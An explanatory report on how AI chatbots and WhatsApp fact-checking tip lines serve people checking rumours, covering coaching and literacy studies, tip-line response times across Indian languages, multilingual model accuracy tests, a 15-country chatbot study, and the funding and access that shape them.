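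People who used the coach opened fewer sources, although it was meant to make them consult more. Nearly all of them started with the chat and spent an average of three minutes on it, in a study expected to take seven. Participants who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. The coach may therefore have used up the time and patience people needed for lateral reading.

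Some participants liked the coaching. One wrote, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking." But another told the coach, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you", which is an understandable reaction from someone who wants to know whether a treatment works. The study didn't test participants later, so it doesn't show whether the coaching helped them with their next search.

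### Lessons and courses

People may be more patient with questions in a classroom, where the purpose is to learn. But the gains from teaching people to judge information often fade. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved discernment by 26.5% in the United States, but the improvement did not last. According to research that Churina and colleagues review, lessons in lateral reading improve people's methods and accuracy, though learners still rely on weak signs of credibility.

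Training on a narrower task can also work. In one study, analysts became better at telling real images from AI-made ones after training. In a separate comparison of five short lessons, which the paper cites, the most effective lesson pointed out typical flaws in AI-made images. People may need to keep updating this skill, because newer generators make fewer of the old mistakes.

People also need a reason to use what they learn. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) tested a lesson on checking pictures against their captions and found that incentives improved both discernment and checking. In daily life, people are not usually rewarded for checking a forwarded photograph.

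Few of the courses that involve AI have measured whether students judge online claims better afterwards:

- In a French middle school, 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 took part in a study of a two-hour workshop on questioning chatbots' answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that it improved how they used a chatbot in a science task. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so differences between classes may explain part of the result.
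- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that breaks an argument into a claim, the evidence and the assumption connecting them. If a student says that a candidate is unfit because a friend was involved in a scandal, the tutor asks for proof that the friend's behaviour affected the candidate's. Twenty people rated it above ordinary chatbots, but a rating doesn't show that they became better at spotting fallacies.
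- *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes a contest for 108 teams from 18 Australian universities on a purpose-built social network with 4,000 AI-run "citizens". Its aim is to give other teachers enough detail to run something similar.
- *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* describes a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders, some of whom used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which coaches through questions. It concerns scientific reasoning, not checking claims online.

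The Digital Inquiry Group, which began at Stanford University and develops lessons in judging online sources, has given teachers advice on AI but has not offered a trial of AI lessons. In Education Week (2024), it urged schools to teach the limits of AI together with basic internet searching for fact-checking. In Education Week (2025), it suggested that teachers use an AI tool only if they can model the thinking they want students to learn while using it. By that standard, a chatbot that hands students a verdict would be a poor choice for a fact-checking lesson, even if the verdict were always right.

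## Who is left out: languages, price and tip lines

Most people in the studies above read English and judged claims that researchers showed them. In countries such as India and Indonesia, many rumours spread on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. This means Meta can't label a false message, volunteers can't attach a note to it, and fact-checkers don't see it unless somebody shows it to them.

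A tip line is a WhatsApp number that a fact-checking organisation advertises so that anyone can forward a suspicious message and ask whether it is true. The first official one opened for the 2019 Indian general election, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025). India had over 400 million WhatsApp users by 2022.

### From a forwarded message to an answer

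Suppose a woman in the southern Indian city of Kurnool receives a message in Telugu saying that inhaling steam cures COVID-19, and forwards it to a tip line. Many tip lines run on Check, software made by the non-profit Meedan. Check compares her message with fact-checks already published by the organisation running the tip line, much as Full Fact's software matches claims. If one covers steam, she gets it immediately.

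If no published fact-check matches a message sent to a tip line, the message waits for a human fact-checker. The software groups it with others that make the same claim, so the fact-checker sees one item that 40 people have sent instead of 40 items. If the fact-checker later publishes a verdict, the service sends it to the person who asked.

The immediate answer depends on how much the organisation has published. An archive with thousands of fact-checks in English and a hundred in Telugu will seldom contain a Telugu match. Language models trained on many languages give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so they could match the message about steam to an English article. But the woman would then receive the article in English unless someone translated it.

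Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters and mix in English words, which causes further trouble. Shahi and Hale put the question "Kya Maharashtra lockdown huwa hai" ("Has the state of Maharashtra locked down?") through Google Translate, which returned "Is Maharashtra Lokhadun?". They also had to correct the language label on 36 tips by hand.

Only 37.6% of the tips in their study were text, and the rest included pictures, videos and voice messages. Voice messages matter most to people who read with difficulty or cannot see the screen, but software has to transcribe a recording before it can search for a match. Speech recognition learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and Telugu has far fewer of these than English. If software gets 5% of words wrong, it transcribes a ten-word claim perfectly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it gets 20% wrong, this falls to 11%. Matching by meaning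 tolerates some of these errors, but not a wrong name or number. People who cannot read the reply also need it as speech.

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit assessed recordings that people suspected were AI-made. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian industry group, set it up with Meta's support, and from April 2024 people could forward voice messages and videos to its WhatsApp number, according to Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024). The unit's head told the World Economic Forum (2024) that staff ran a file through detection tools, consulted outside experts and then sent the person an assessment. This takes longer than matching text, but detection tools make too many mistakes to be the sole basis for a public verdict.

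### What happened to 580 tips

Shahi and Hale examined 580 text messages that 451 people sent to the tip lines of six Indian fact-checking organisations between March and May 2021, when five regions were holding elections and India's second wave of COVID-19 was at its worst. Hale is director of research at Meedan. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
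|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 271 | 199 | 110 |
| Average days until a fact-check appeared | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 |
| Rated true, false or partly false | 36% | 26% | 43% |
| No such verdict | 64% | 74% | 57% |

People who wrote in Telugu waited about a day longer than people who wrote in English, but were the most likely to get a verdict. The paper gives an overall average wait of 2.92 days, although its figures for the three languages work out to about 2.6.

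The largest gap is in languages the table doesn't include. The elections were in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry, where most people speak Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali. Shahi and Hale left out languages with too few checked tips, and they describe the number of tips fact-checkers dealt with in these regional languages as negligible. They suggest that more fact-checkers need to work in these languages, and that people may not know they can send tips in their own language.

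Fact-checkers gave no verdict on two-thirds of the tips in the study. They marked these as out of scope or inconclusive, or asked for more information. Some were not claims, such as "what is the capital of India" and a question about what to do when a bank refuses coins. One person wrote that the matter was serious and asked somebody to talk to them. But a warning that 276 newspaper distributors in Jaipur had tested positive for the coronavirus got only a request for more information.

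Of the 196 tips that got a verdict, 58 (30%) were rated true. In Telugu, 19 of the 47 verdicts were "true". Tip lines can therefore reassure people who doubt accurate messages, which Wack and Warren found X's Community Notes cannot do.

Some people followed up on their tips soon after sending them, perhaps because they thought they were writing to a machine. In 2024 the news site Rest of World criticised India's tip lines in an article that it later retracted. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that Ruby Dhingra, managing editor of the fact-checking site Newschecker, replied that the tip lines had never been meant to answer every query automatically and immediately. That is a fair account of the design, but an answer that arrives days later is of little use to someone deciding tonight whether to forward a health warning.

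### More messages than people can read

Larger services also set most messages aside. The Press Information Bureau (PIB), the Indian government's press office, has a unit that checks claims about the government. PIB counted 261,859 requests between April 2020 and March 2026, and rejected 187,153 of them (71%) because they had nothing to do with the government. The remaining 74,706 led to about 2,900 published checks, or about one for every 25 requests. The unit was still taking requests in 2026, but it can't replace an independent checker because it judges claims about the government it belongs to.

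According to Meedan's *Indonesia election 2024*, four tip lines in Indonesia received 14,809 messages between October 2023 and February 2024, around the presidential election, or about 100 a day. The most common election question, about government money for young traders, came up just over 60 times, about 0.4% of all messages. Grouping similar messages therefore saves less work than one might expect.

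Meedan reports that people who run tip lines also receive video calls at all hours, pornography, job enquiries and requests to meet celebrities, and that some have closed their lines as a result.

Tip lines show fact-checkers much of what is circulating. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) compared the 2019 Indian tip line with messages from large public WhatsApp groups. Where the tip line had received at least five different versions of a claim, on average 91% of them also appeared in the public groups. It also found that the more often people shared a text in those groups, the likelier it was to reach the tip line. But people send tip lines messages they doubt, and those who agree with a message have no reason to ask about it. Hate speech about Rohingya refugees spread during the Indonesian election, and the coordinator of the fact-checking coalition there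 said that none of it reached the tip lines.

### Who still runs them

Meedan's *Check* reports that 58 tip lines used the software in 2025, in 34 languages and dialects, with 143,631 users. The tip lines ran on WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber.

Funding for tip lines is less secure than their technology. Meedan supplies technology to most of Meta's fact-checking partners that run WhatsApp tip lines, according to its *Meta divests from information integrity*. Meta had already begun to pay less for checking on WhatsApp in 2024, Huang and Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom*. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession, found in its survey for the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) that Meta's programme provided on average 34.3% of the revenue of 137 organisations in 2025,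 down from 45.5% a year earlier. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%.

Organisations that work in small languages have few customers. Meta was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). Worldwide, more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped in 2025 and 10 started. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in June, in 116 countries and 70 languages. Most of the world's thousands of languages therefore have no fact-checker, although many of their speakers also know a more widely spoken language.

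Each closure also weakens the software, because a tip line that publishes fewer checks has fewer to match with new messages, and more messages then wait for a smaller staff. Another organisation's archive could fill part of the gap, but in Shahi and Hale's data nobody had sent checked tips to more than one organisation. A person whose usual tip line has not checked a rumour will probably not learn that another one has. Meedan announced that four Indian fact-checkers had agreed to share their tip-line data for the 2024 election.

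### Accuracy by language and by place

People can ask a language model about a claim without waiting in a queue. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well models judge claims across languages. It used 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated plainly true or plainly false. The researchers asked eight models about them as an ordinary user would, for instance by adding "Est-ce vrai?" ("Is this true?") to a French claim. Two people read each reply and recorded it as "true", "false" or "other". Any hedged answer, including "probably false", counted as "other". The researchers tested a ninth model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, only with detailed instructions to act as a professional fact-checker.

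Small models were confident and often wrong, while large ones were usually right but seldom committed themselves. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict 27% of the time and Meta's small Llama-2 7B model 82% of the time. When they did commit themselves, GPT-4 was right in 81% of cases and the Llama model in 63%. For every 100 claims, that works out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | No definite verdict |
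|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 | 5 | 73 |
| Llama-2 7B | 52 | 30 | 18 |

The Llama model gives more than twice as many right answers as GPT-4 but also six times as many wrong ones, and its users cannot tell which are which. Some of GPT-4's 73 undecided answers leaned toward the right answer, so this scoring understates how useful it was.

Definite verdicts on Hindi and Portuguese claims were up to 4.3% less accurate than those on English claims. The place a claim was about made a larger difference. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about richer countries (the "Global North") with 1,000 about poorer ones (the "Global South"). Five of the models were between 6.2% and 12.1% less accurate on the Global South claims. GPT-4o was 3.9% less accurate, which could be chance. Most of the larger models also gave definite verdicts on these claims 22% to 28% less often.

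*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result from a different method, testing 12 open models in several languages. The models were most truthful in English and least in Basque, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. Across languages, the models did better on questions of universal knowledge than on questions that depended on a place or time. A model that has learned from English text that steam doesn't cure COVID-19 can usually say so in Telugu, but it is much less likely to answer correctly, in any language, whether the district hospital in Kurnool has run out of oxygen.

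*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found larger weaknesses in the five models it covers, which did worse on under-represented languages and on factual statements in particular. All three tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and Qazi and colleagues allowed no web search. Current chatbots are far more capable and can search the web, which should narrow the gap for anything that local newspapers put online but helps little when nobody has published anything on the subject.

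*Scaling Truth* probably understates the gap, because it tested only claims from published fact-checks and so left out languages that have no fact-checkers.

### Fifteen countries and eight free chatbots

A study by the Media and Journalism Research Center is closer to what people see on their phones. In 2025 its evaluators asked the free versions of eight chatbots, in English and in local languages, to describe 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India and the health service in Romania. One set of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and a different set scored the answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

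Average scores were high nearly everywhere. The United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt scored above 4.1 overall, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Factuality was highest in Brazil and Egypt (4.38), so the gap isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

The chatbots described the persecution of gay and transgender people in Egypt in detail, because human rights groups have documented it for decades. Local and specialist reporters describe abuses by the security forces in West Papua, a region of Indonesia, but the chatbots often mentioned only "long-standing tensions" there. They explained the funding and staff shortages in Romania's hospitals but largely left out the fires and infection scandals that Romanians argue about.

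The half-point difference between countries is weak evidence, because each country had only two or three topics, the topics varied by country, and a strict panel would lower a country's score as much as a weak answer would. The scores also combine questions in English with questions in local languages, so they don't measure what a person loses by asking in Hindi. The experts rated general descriptions, which are easier to get right than a verdict on a new rumour. Grok scored highest, with 4.59, although it did badly on war footage.

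### What people get without paying

The choice of free chatbot affected scores more than the country did. Gemini scored 4.35, second to Grok, followed by ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63), which was almost a full point below Grok. Meta AI also came last in the Which? test in Britain, and it is the chatbot WhatsApp users are most likely to have at hand, because Meta builds it into the app.

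OpenAI opened a WhatsApp number for ChatGPT in December 2024, and about 50 million people used it, according to Techlomedia's *OpenAI’s 1-800-ChatGPT Service on WhatsApp to Shut Down in January 2026* (2025). Meta then barred AI providers from the interface that businesses use to run WhatsApp accounts. The new rule forced out bots from Perplexity, Luzia and Poke as well as ChatGPT, which had to leave by 15 January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT to exit WhatsApp after Meta policy change*. People can still install ChatGPT's own app, but they need to know it exists and have phone storage and a data allowance.

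Wack and Warren note that by October 2026, Grok was replying on X only to paying subscribers at times of high demand. These periods often follow breaking news, when false posts spread fastest and Community Notes have yet to appear. People who don't pay can still open Grok separately and paste in the post, but this takes more effort and leaves no public reply for others to read.

The 15-country study did not test paid versions, so it is harder to say how much worse the free answers are. The earlier comparison of commercial models gives some idea, because free services tend to rely on cheaper models. In that comparison, the cheaper models labelled more than two-thirds of true claims false.

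Qazi and colleagues worry that small organisations will have to use small, overconfident models because better ones cost too much. At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with the smallest models, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview, which was 84% accurate and gave a definite verdict on 72% of claims. Running all 14,809 Indonesian messages through GPT-4o would have cost about $33, and through o1-preview about $1,300. Models of that quality now cost far less, so a tip line's main expense is the person who reads the model's verdict before it goes out.

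### Whether a free chatbot is better than no fact-checker

The Media and Journalism Research Center argues that free chatbots already provide a "floor" of civic information that is higher and more neutral than many human-written texts. Where textbooks are old or the government controls the press, an average score of about 4 out of 5 is an improvement on what people had before.

Chatbots reach far more people than fact-checking tip lines do. In less than a year, ChatGPT's WhatsApp number had about 350 times as many users as all of Check's tip lines had in 2025. Most of those users were probably not checking rumours, but if one in 100 had asked about a single claim, that would be 500,000 people, more than three times Check's total. Chatbots also answer in seconds, while Indian fact-checkers took two to three days, and two-thirds of the people who wrote to them got no verdict.

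If the chatbot were wrong on one claim in five, 100,000 of those 500,000 people would get a wrong answer. Whether that is worse than no answer depends on the claim. The error rate should be much lower for a well-known health myth, and people who would otherwise have no one to ask are better off with the chatbot. For a local rumour, such as one about a new virus strain in Kurnool, the chatbot may have no sources to search, whereas a fact-checker can call the hospital.

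Chatbots also rely on the organisations they might replace. In the research by Wack and others described earlier, models were better at rejecting false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered. BOOM, one of India's leading fact-checkers, published 1,067 checks in 2025 (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*), and a chatbot can find each of them. A tip line also shows journalists which rumours are spreading, sometimes before they appear in public groups. If people ask a chatbot in private instead, only the company that runs it can see their questions.

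Chatbots and fact-checkers could share the work. Many of the tips that got no verdict in India were ordinary questions about banks, exams or where to find the news, and a chatbot could answer most of these immediately in the person's own language. Fact-checkers would then have more time for claims nobody has checked. On WhatsApp, this may depend on whether Meta lets a fact-checker's tip line use another company's model.
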